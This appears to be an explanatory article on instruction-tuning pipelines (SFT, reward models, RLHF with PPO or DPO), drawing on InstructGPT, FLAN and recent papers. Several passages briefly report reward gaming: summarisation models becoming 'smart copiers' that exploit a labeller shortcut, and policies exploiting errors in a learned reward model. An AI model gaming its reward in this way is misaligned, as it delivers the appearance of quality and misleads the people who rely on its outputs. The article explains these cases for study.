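# Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF with PPO or DPO: how instruction-tuning pipelines work and what they optimise

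## What is an instruction-tuning pipeline, and why was it built?

An instruction-tuning pipeline is a series of training stages for turning a language model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. It starts from a base model, a neural network trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Everything developers do to the model after that is called post-training. In the classic pipeline, paid workers called labellers first write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate those answers. This stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Labellers then compare answers produced by the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a scoring function to these comparisons and train the model to score well on it, originally with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation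 (PPO). Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the model on the comparisons without a separate scoring function.

### What a base model does with a request

OpenAI gave GPT-3, its base model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), a prompt that defined "serendipity" and then asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 produced three more definitions of serendipity, each followed by the same instruction. InstructGPT, the same model after instruction tuning, wrote a sentence about a woman who stumbles on the right job in a new city. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) print the two outputs side by side in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They chose the prompt to help show a range of tasks, but did not pick among the outputs.

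GPT-3's output is quite good as a prediction. A page that contains that line is probably a vocabulary worksheet, where one exercise follows another. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave much the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that the model guesses at a pattern, as if the request were text on some random webpage.

Making a base model larger is not enough to fix this. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, a much later and larger base model, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about Jeb Bush, John McCain, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Both outputs contained the correct name, but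 a person would accept only the second as an answer.

Users of GPT-3 could get what they wanted by writing the start of a document that would naturally continue with it. To get baby names, for example, they would type a heading and a numbered list with two names filled in and the third left blank. This worked for people who knew the trick, but OpenAI wanted a model that didn't require it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributes the need for such prompts to GPT-3's training objective, which was to predict the next word of internet text rather than to safely perform the task a user has in mind.

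### Prompts, responses and probabilities

Suppose a user pastes in a job advertisement and writes "Write a cover letter for this job". That text is the prompt, and whatever the model returns is the response. Response A is a finished letter, and response B is a question about what the applicant wants to stress. For simplicity, we treat these as the only possible responses, though a real model could produce an enormous number of others. All numbers in this example, here and later, are invented.

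A language model gives every possible response some probability, and this makes it a policy in the sense used in reinforcement learning: a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in a given situation. The situation is the prompt $x$, the action is the whole response $y$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy $\pi$ gives to that response. The model builds the response one token at a time, so this probability is a product:

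$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

If a model gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 in turn, the response has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01. A cover letter has several hundred tokens, and its probability is so small that researchers work with the logarithm instead, which turns the product into a sum. The natural logarithms for the three-token response are −0.69, −1.61 and −2.30, so its log-probability is about −4.6. A response with a probability of 1 has a log-probability of zero, and less likely responses have more negative values. Raising a response's log-probability means making the model more likely to produce it.

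Later stages of the pipeline also need a measure of how far training has moved a policy from where it began. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, one samples responses from the new policy, subtracts each response's log-probability under the old policy from its log-probability under the new one, and averages the differences.

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

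Suppose the old policy wrote the letter (response A) half the time and asked the question (response B) half the time, and the new one writes the letter 90% of the time. Response A contributes 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5), about 0.53, and response B contributes 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), about −0.16. Their sum, the divergence, is about 0.37. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, and it is never negative.

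The divergence depends on the order of the two policies. Swapping them here gives 0.51. The difference grows at the extremes. If the new policy never asks the question, the divergence in the first order is log 2, or 0.69, which is the maximum in this example. In the swapped order it is infinite. RLHF uses the first order, so its penalty is heavy for responses that the old model would almost never have given, but limited when the new model abandons an old habit. If the old policy had asked the question only 5% of the time, never asking it would give a divergence of 0.05.

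### From simulated robots to written instructions

The part of the pipeline that learns from comparisons comes from work on simulated robots and video games. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can, and somebody has to specify that reward. This is easy in a game with a score, but nobody knows how to write a reward for scrambling an egg as a function of a robot's sensor readings. A person cannot always demonstrate the task either, for instance when the robot has many joints and a body very unlike a human's, but can still recognise a good attempt.

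Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built their method on that ability. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better one, which took them three to five seconds. The researchers fitted a reward function to these choices and trained the policy on it, while the contractors compared new clips from the improving policy. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious hand-written reward. Learning from human ratings already had a long history, as the researchers acknowledge, but they scaled it up to deep networks and bodies with dozens of degrees of freedom. They also found that collecting comparisons during training, and not only before it, kept the policy from exploiting flaws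 in the fitted reward.

Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a pretrained language model in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They used the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 as the policy and had labellers choose the best of four continuations of a text. For changes of style, such as making continuations more cheerful or more descriptive, 5,000 comparisons were enough, and people preferred the tuned model's text to the original's 86% of the time. Following earlier work on dialogue, they penalised the policy for its KL divergence from the original model, because a policy optimised for a learned reward without such a penalty drifts into incoherent text.

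Summarisation went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the models had become what the paper calls "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the article and skipped the preamble. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but not to the article's first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were looking for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. If so, the training had worked as designed, but the preferences it optimised partly reflected this shortcut.

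Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to summarisation with larger models and much closer supervision of the labellers. They explained that imitation alone falls short because training a model to match human summaries penalises an invented fact no more than a harmless choice of synonym, and because the model also learns from the poor summaries in the data. On Reddit posts, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a purely supervised model ten times the size. Part of the advantage came from length, since the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries. For the 6.7-billion-parameter models, length explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training, but the comparison-trained model still beat the human summaries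 about 65% of the time after Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length. Their procedure began with supervised fine-tuning, then trained a reward model (a network that gives a response a single score), and then used PPO with a KL penalty that kept the policy near the supervised model.

A separate line of research taught models to follow instructions without human comparisons. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took more than 60 existing language datasets, rephrased each as a set of instructions, and fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on them. The resulting model, FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had worked examples in its prompt. The researchers named the method instruction tuning, by which they meant only supervised fine-tuning on instruction data. People now also use the term for the whole pipeline, and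 that wider sense applies below.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI combined general instructions with human comparisons in InstructGPT, which it announced in January 2022. Customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions because it did not reliably follow them, so OpenAI had few real instructions to train on, and labellers wrote the first prompts. OpenAI trained an early version on demonstrations alone, released it to customers in January 2021, and collected the requests people typed into its test interface.

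For the full pipeline Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. The training then went through three steps:

1. Labellers wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, nine in ten of which came from the labellers themselves, and GPT-3 learned to imitate the demonstrations.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, most of them from customers, labellers ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict which of two responses they would prefer.
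3. On about 31,000 customer prompts the policy wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and PPO adjusted the policy towards higher scores. A KL penalty discouraged it from straying far from the supervised model. This step used no new human labels.

Developers can repeat the second and third steps using comparisons of the newest policy's responses, though most of InstructGPT's comparisons were of responses from the supervised models.

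Labellers compared the models' responses to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time. GPT-3 did better when well-chosen examples were placed before the request, but labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71 ± 4% of the time. The finding that drew the most notice was that labellers preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger.

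There are reasons to discount these figures a little. The test prompts came from people who were already using an instruction-following model, which puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage. However, Ouyang and colleagues got much the same results with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and with new labellers who had produced none of the training data. The judges were also reading other people's requests and had to infer what the writers wanted, a limitation that neither check removes.

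Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN datasets, and labellers preferred InstructGPT to that model 78 ± 4% of the time. A likely reason is that academic datasets lean towards tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

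InstructGPT's outputs also contained invented information about half as often as GPT-3's on tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text (21% against 41%). It showed no real improvement on tests of social bias. It also made mistakes, such as offering several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, without challenging the premise.

On several public benchmarks, however, the PPO model did clearly worse than the GPT-3 it came from, an effect that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They feared that developers would avoid any alignment method that made models less capable. To counter the effect, they paired each PPO step that raised the reward with a step that raised the log-probability of text from GPT-3's original training data. They call the model trained this way InstructGPT. The largest models scored as follows with no worked examples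 in the prompt.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT only | PPO | PPO with pretraining updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, reasoning over a passage (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation (accuracy, %) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

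The mixture recovered most of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation, and raised the model's HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. It recovered very little on DROP, where supervised fine-tuning alone had already caused most of the loss, so reinforcement learning was not the only cause. When the prompt contains worked examples, the model trained with the mixture comes closer to GPT-3 on DROP, scoring 33.3 against 35.3, and matches it on SQuADv2. The model apparently still had some of the missing ability but needed a clearer prompt to use it.

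A stronger KL penalty was not an adequate substitute for training on pretraining text. When Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty's weight to 100 times the normal setting on the smallest model, the benchmark losses remained and the reward fell sharply. A plausible reason is that the penalty applies only to responses to the training prompts, while pretraining text covers many subjects that customers had not asked about.

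Training the largest InstructGPT model this way took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. OpenAI concluded that the process mostly "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, since so little training was unlikely to have taught it much that was new. Lambert thinks this is true of light post-training but less and less true of leading models, whose developers now use far more computation for reinforcement learning.

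When OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, it said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data. Lambert calls InstructGPT's three steps the canonical recipe, though RLHF is now one part of a longer post-training process.

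## What does supervised fine-tuning optimise?

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict the next token, as pretraining does, but on prompts paired with example responses instead of web pages. Only the responses count towards the loss.

### From a demonstration to a loss

A base model reads a single string, so developers first use a chat template to join each prompt and response into one. The template adds special markers that show where the user's message begins and where the response begins and ends. The model learns to stop because it is trained to predict the end marker like any other token. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which kept writing after naming the president, had not learned to do this.

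For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. This is the cross-entropy loss, and it is simply the response's log-probability with the sign reversed. The three-token response in the earlier example had a log-probability of about −4.6, so its loss is 4.6 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The sum starts at the first token of the response because developers usually mask the prompt, as Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) note in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. The model therefore gets no credit for predicting what users type.

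Each training step raises the probability of the tokens in the demonstration at the expense of all the others. The model predicts token $t$ using the demonstrator's earlier tokens, never tokens it generated itself.

### Copying the demonstrators

Suppose labellers respond to many requests like the one for a cover letter. In 80% of cases they write a finished letter, and in 20% they ask what the applicant wants to stress. A dataset usually holds one demonstration per prompt, so this mixture comes from many similar prompts that the model cannot tell apart. If $p(y \mid x)$ is the distribution of demonstrations, the average loss splits into two parts:

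$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The first part, $H(p) = -\sum_y p \log p$, is the entropy of the demonstrations, a measure of how varied they are. Training cannot change it, so minimising the SFT loss is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between the demonstrations and the policy. Lambert derives this line by line. The divergence reaches zero when the policy gives every response the same probability as the demonstrators do.

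In the example, the entropy is −0.8 log 0.8 − 0.2 log 0.2 ≈ 0.50 nats, and no policy can have a lower average loss.

| Policy (letter / question) | Average loss (nats) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 80% / 20% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| 100% / 0% | infinite | infinite |

The infinite loss in the last row comes from the order of the two distributions, which is the reverse of the order in RLHF's KL penalty. The SFT loss averages over the demonstrators' responses, so it heavily penalises a policy for never giving a response that they sometimes give. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves this in general, and concludes that SFT fits how often demonstrators gave each response, without explicitly separating correct responses from incorrect ones.

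The loss calculation does not include what the applicant wanted. The 99% policy would serve applicants better than the 80% policy if they all preferred a finished letter, but its loss is nearly twice as high. Even if they all preferred the question, the policy with the lowest loss would still write the letter four times out of five. SFT trains a model to copy what demonstrators do, in the same proportions, without measuring which response is better. Researchers call this kind of training behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert.

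### FLAN and the choice of demonstrations

Since the model copies its demonstrations, its behaviour depends heavily on which ones developers choose. For FLAN, Wei and colleagues sorted 62 existing language datasets into 12 clusters by task type and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. Some templates reversed the task, for instance by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging whether a given review was positive.

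To test whether the model had learned to follow instructions in general, they held out whole types of task from training. For example, the version of FLAN they tested on natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) was trained on no datasets of that type. Under this rule, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, but that count uses the template that worked best on each dataset's development data.

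Further experiments showed what the gain depended on:

- **Variety of tasks.** Average performance on held-out types of task rose as the researchers went from one training cluster to seven, and it had not levelled off.
- **Size.** Instruction tuning helped the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but made those with 8 billion or fewer worse at unseen tasks. Wei and colleagues suggest that the training tasks used up the smaller models' capacity.
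- **Instructions.** Models trained on bare inputs and outputs, or on inputs labelled only with the dataset's name, did much worse than FLAN. Practice on many tasks was not enough without the instructions.

FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tasks that already amount to finishing a sentence. The harm instruction tuning did to small models was probably specific to FLAN's data and setup, since labellers rated the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT highly.

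Fine-tuning on FLAN's data worked poorly for the requests of OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on about a million FLAN examples and compared it with the same model fine-tuned on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Labellers preferred the FLAN version only 29.8 ± 2% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. Academic tasks include little open-ended writing, and public datasets rarely contain the range of inputs that real users type. The result is unsurprising under the KL reading, since training on a million examples only brought GPT-3 closer to the answers in those datasets.

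### How long to train

Developers commonly decide when to stop training by watching the validation loss, which is the same loss measured on demonstrations kept out of training. InstructGPT's supervised models reached their lowest validation loss after one epoch, or one pass through the training data. Ouyang and colleagues trained them for 16 epochs anyway, because the reward model's scores and human ratings both kept improving, and they used the reward model's scores to choose the final version.

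The cover letters suggest how this can happen. If the share of letters in a model's responses drifts from 80% to 99%, its loss on held-out demonstrations becomes much worse, because one in five demonstrations is a question and the model now gives questions almost no probability. Yet most raters may be happy with its responses, since nearly all of them are letters. Validation loss measures how well the model's probabilities cover the full range of what demonstrators might write, while a rater sees only the response the model gives.

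More recent experiments found the same split between validation loss and ratings. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge of the company Baseten trained 8-billion-parameter models on 5,000 examples from each of four customers' tasks. Validation loss was lowest at about two epochs in every case, while an AI judge's scores on the trained task held steady or rose through eight epochs. But general instruction-following often got worse. When they trained all the parameters of Qwen3-8B on customer-support data, its score on IFEval, a test of obeying explicit constraints, fell from 0.78 before tuning to 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight. A model can therefore get good ratings on the trained task while getting worse at others. InstructGPT's raters would have been less likely to miss such a decline, since its prompts covered many kinds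 of task, but they too judged responses to prompts similar to those in training.

Kopiczko and colleagues found a much larger benefit from repetition when the demonstrations contained long reasoning. They trained Olmo3-7B, an openly released base model, for 51,200 updates in each run. One pass over 51,200 examples produced an average accuracy of 17% on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, while 32 passes over 1,600 examples produced 39%. Some of this gain came from the model learning to finish its responses, because an attempt cut off at the length limit gives no answer. After one pass, 24% of attempts reached an end marker before the limit, compared with 89% after 32 passes.

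O'Neill and colleagues found that fresh examples beat repeated ones in every comparison, but they compared validation loss, which rose in Kopiczko and colleagues' runs as accuracy improved. The two sets of results therefore don't necessarily conflict. Fresh data is better for predicting held-out demonstrations, but a small set seen many times can work better for getting a model to adopt a format and follow it to the end.

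### Where the demonstrations come from

InstructGPT's labellers wrote their demonstrations by hand. In 2025 and 2026, developers were using other models to generate many of theirs, a practice known as distillation. Paying people to write long reasoning is expensive, and a stronger "teacher" model can produce it in bulk. Olmo 3 went through two epochs of SFT on more than 2 million samples. The reasoning data released for its 7-billion-parameter model is distilled and covers mathematics, coding, precise instruction-following and general conversation.

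SFT on distilled data moves the student towards the teacher's distribution, including the teacher's faults. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B on mathematical solutions from two Qwen3 teachers, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters. They measured the share of problems that the student solved at least once in several attempts. When they raised the training budget from 6,400 to 25,600 updates, the best result rose from 55.0% to 66.6% with the larger teacher but fell from 54.0% to 49.5% with the smaller one.

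Demonstrations with wrong final answers were still useful, though. Students trained only on the large teacher's failed solutions did about as well as those trained on its correct ones, and slightly better on two of the three tests. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the failures came from harder problems, which may have made them more instructive. The quality of reasoning data seems to depend on the difficulty of the problem and how the teacher works through it, as well as on whether the answer is right.

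Developers can also bring a standard of quality into SFT by selecting or editing the data. In O'Neill and colleagues' customer tasks, a model drafted each response, an evaluator graded it and explained any failure, and the model revised the draft until it passed. The loss function is unchanged, but the trained model now learns to imitate a distribution that the evaluator has shaped. If an evaluator rejected every response that asked a question, the cover-letter data would go from 80/20 to 100/0, and the best policy would never ask. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their results, because they built the data to pass the same judge that later scored the models.

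### Errors that compound

During training the model continues the demonstrator's text, but in use it continues its own, a mismatch researchers call exposure bias. If the model makes an odd choice early in a response, it may then have to continue text unlike anything in its training data. Similarly, a network trained on a good driver's driving gets few examples of how to return to the lane, because a good driver rarely leaves it.

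Ross, Gordon and Bagnell set out the classic worst case in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). An imitator that errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in situations the expert would reach can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ errors over $T$ steps, because one early error can lead to errors at every later step. With an error rate of 0.1% and 500 steps, independent errors would average half an error in total, while the worst case allows 250. In their remedy, DAgger, the learner acts, the expert provides the correct action for each situation the learner reached, and these answers are added to the training data. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) describes the equivalent for language models, on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the response and the teacher supplies a target for each token.

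The quadratic worst case doesn't necessarily apply to SFT. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that training with the log loss, the one SFT uses, can avoid it if some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the expert exactly. In the simplest version, a developer picks from a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies using $n$ demonstrations. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

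$$D_H^2(\hat\pi, \pi^\star) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $\pi^\star$ is the expert and $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance, a measure of the gap between two distributions over whole responses. For any quality score between 0 and 1, the imitator's average falls short of the expert's by no more than $D_H$. The length of the response does not appear in the bound.

This result assumes that the model can reproduce the expert, which a small student copying a much stronger teacher, for example, cannot do. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) dropped the assumption in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They constructed cases where a good imitator exists, but next-token training picks a model whose squared distance from the expert is larger by a factor proportional to the sequence length. They also proved that no objective that sums a per-token loss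 can avoid such growth in general.

Practical results so far fit this picture. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports that well-tuned training on teacher-written responses recovered the teachers' abilities about as well as on-policy distillation. It also cites earlier work in which plain SFT matched a teacher that shared the student's base model. In that case, the student can presumably closely reproduce the teacher.

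### Facts the model does not know

A demonstration may contain a fact that the base model never learned. The loss raises the probability of that fact just as it would for a fact the model had learned. A common conjecture is that this trains the model to produce confident statements that nothing it has learned supports.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this with Google's PaLM 2-S. They sorted factual questions by how reliably the base model could answer them, then fine-tuned it on different mixtures. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and test accuracy fell roughly linearly as it learned the unknown ones. When every training fact was unknown, a model stopped early correctly answered 95.6% of the questions that the base model had reliably answered. After it had memorised the whole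 training set, it answered 55.8%. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts prevented most of the damage. Training on facts the model got right some of the time gave higher overall accuracy than training only on the facts it knew best.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught a model up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. Learning a million facts with realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while learning facts with random identifiers never reduced it by more than 4. The two sets should have been equally harmful if SFT did its damage by teaching the model to assert things it does not know. Instead, new facts seem to overwrite old ones that the model represents in a similar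 way.

This is good evidence about forgetting, but it does not settle the original conjecture. Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model used to answer the question correctly, so their measure would not detect whether the model had also become more likely to guess at things it never knew.

They addressed this by adding a KL term that keeps the model's predictions close to those of a snapshot from early in training, much as RLHF keeps the policy close to a reference model. In their main experiment, where half the training facts were new, this cut the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new ones. The problem was smaller with ordinary instruction data. After training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with standard SFT and 1.7 points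 below with the KL term. An AI judge rated the two models' responses about equally.

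## How do human comparisons become a reward, and whose preferences does it hold?

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the demonstrators' mixture of responses, but does not measure which responses are better. To measure this, labellers choose between responses. Developers then fit a reward model to those choices so that it can score responses no labeller has seen.

### Ranking responses

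InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ preference pairs, so four responses yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. Ranking produces many pairs with little labelling effort, but the pairs overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together prevented this, and the model then had to process each response only once.

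Labellers followed written instructions to skip prompts that were too unclear and, for the training data, to put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm. Such instructions shape the reward. OpenAI also told labellers to favour responses that admitted uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedges too much. For example, when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result.

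### From choices to scores

A ranking contains only an order. To get numbers from it, developers need an assumption about how scores lead to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, named after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying mathematics back to Ernst Zermelo's work on tournament results in 1929. The model makes the chance of preferring one response depend on the difference between the two rewards:

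$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each wins half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95%.

To build InstructGPT's reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took a supervised model, removed the final layer, which predicts tokens, and had the network output a single number instead. For each pair with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

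$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the pairs. This is the same kind of loss as in supervised fine-tuning, but the model now predicts which of two responses a labeller chose.

Suppose labellers prefer the finished cover letter (response A) to the question (response B) in 75% of comparisons. If the reward gap is $d$, the average loss is $-0.75\log\sigma(d) - 0.25\log\sigma(-d)$. This is lowest when $\sigma(d) = 0.75$, which gives $d = \ln(0.75/0.25) = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$ and a loss of 0.56 nats. A gap of zero gives a loss of 0.69. A gap of 3 gives 0.80, because the model is then too confident that labellers will prefer A, which raises the loss on the quarter of comparisons that B wins.

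The loss depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so rewards of 1.10 and 0 fit these choices exactly as well as 101.10 and 100. Ouyang and colleagues therefore set a zero point by shifting the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. Since labellers only compare responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant to each prompt's scores would not change the loss either. A high score therefore does not show that a response is good in absolute terms, and the comparisons would look the same if labellers thought both responses were poor.

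The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that preference odds multiply. If A beats B by three to one and B beats C by three to one, A must beat C by nine to one, or 90% of the time. Real labellers' choices need not follow this rule, especially if the labellers want different things.

### How much signal the labels carry

InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another on 72.6 ± 1.5% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. A separate group of labellers, who produced no training data, agreed with one another 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. Carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement, because the researchers on OpenAI's earlier summarisation project agreed with each other only 73 ± 4% of the time.

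Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the reward model had learned preferences shared across labellers or only those of particular people. They split the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on data from four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the held-out labellers' choices with 69.6 ± 0.9% accuracy, compared with 72.4 ± 0.4% for the labellers they were trained on. Most of what the models had learned therefore applied to other labellers, at least those hired for the same job.

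Disagreement between labellers limits how far a predictor's accuracy can rise above 70%. If two labellers agree on 72.6% of pairs, a predictor that always picked the majority's choice would match an individual labeller between 73% and 84% of the time. The lower figure applies if labellers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the higher one if they split in the same proportion on every pair. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one labeller, so the data were not enough to tell which figure was closer.

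The labellers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they judged responses to prompts that other people had written. Most of those prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who had come off a waiting list that began with the company's own employees. This biased the customer group towards people in the employees' networks. Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that any of these people were the right source of preferences.

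### Testing newer reward models

Researchers now compare reward models on public benchmarks. The best known is RewardBench, where the five strong models examined in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) score between 83.2% and 95.0%. These scores can't be compared with InstructGPT's 72%, because RewardBench uses curated pairs, while InstructGPT's labellers ranked whatever the models had produced. The paper's main conclusion is that a better benchmark score does not guarantee less social bias.

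With scores this high, RewardBench could do little to separate good models, and some of its prompts might have leaked into training data. *UXBench Pro* (2026) describes RewardBench 2 as a response to both problems, with harder tests built from new human prompts. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), RewardBench 2 has 1,865 test items, and in most of them the reward model must pick the best of four responses.

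Accuracy on pairs is also a poor predictor of the results of training on the reward. *UXBench Pro* cites RMB, a benchmark covering 49 real-world scenarios, whose creators found only a weak correlation between pairwise accuracy and the quality of the resulting alignment. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from research on reward hacking, where a policy exploits errors in the reward. A reward model that scores ordinary responses correctly can still badly misjudge the unusual ones that a policy produces when it is trained to get high scores.

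Individual tastes are harder to predict than general quality. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a model can choose the response that suits a particular person. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, did not exceed 76% accuracy in any domain, and larger models were not consistently better. The task is solvable, since an oracle used as a check scored almost perfectly.

### AI judges and written rubrics

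Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model make them instead, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. *RLHS* (2025) cites studies from 2022 and 2023 in which it gave similar results to human feedback. Some of these models, known as generative reward models, write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *RMB* found these particularly promising.

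An AI judge needs a standard. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, the standard is a written list of principles. A rubric is more specific and lists what a good response to a particular prompt or kind of task should contain. A rubric for cover letters might add a point for naming the employer and subtract one for inventing experience. The reward is then the total points.

Written standards are easier to inspect than thousands of individual choices, but someone still has to decide whose preferences count. Halpern and colleagues note that people must agree on a constitution's principles, and somebody must use discretion when two conflict. In the cover-letter example, whoever writes the rubric decides whether asking the applicant a question earns a point or loses one. If the rubric doesn't mention questions, the judge's score depends on its own training, which probably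 included human comparisons.

Researchers can test judges on questions with a correct answer. *Diffusion Reward Models* describes one such benchmark, JudgeBench, which labels its pairs by factual and logical correctness. Such tests don't help when two people reasonably want different responses. AI feedback has not entirely replaced human feedback, since *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) still describes RLHF as a technique that all the leading laboratories use.

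### One reward fitted to many people

The 75% preference for the finished letter could arise in two ways. Every labeller might choose the letter three times out of four, or three quarters of them might always want the letter while the rest always want the question. The fitted gap is 1.10 in both cases. The standard reward model treats all the variation as noise around one shared opinion, which makes sense in the first case but not the second.

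*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the resulting reward as the utility function of a "mythical" user, the single person whose tastes would best explain everyone's choices. There may be no one in the population with those tastes.

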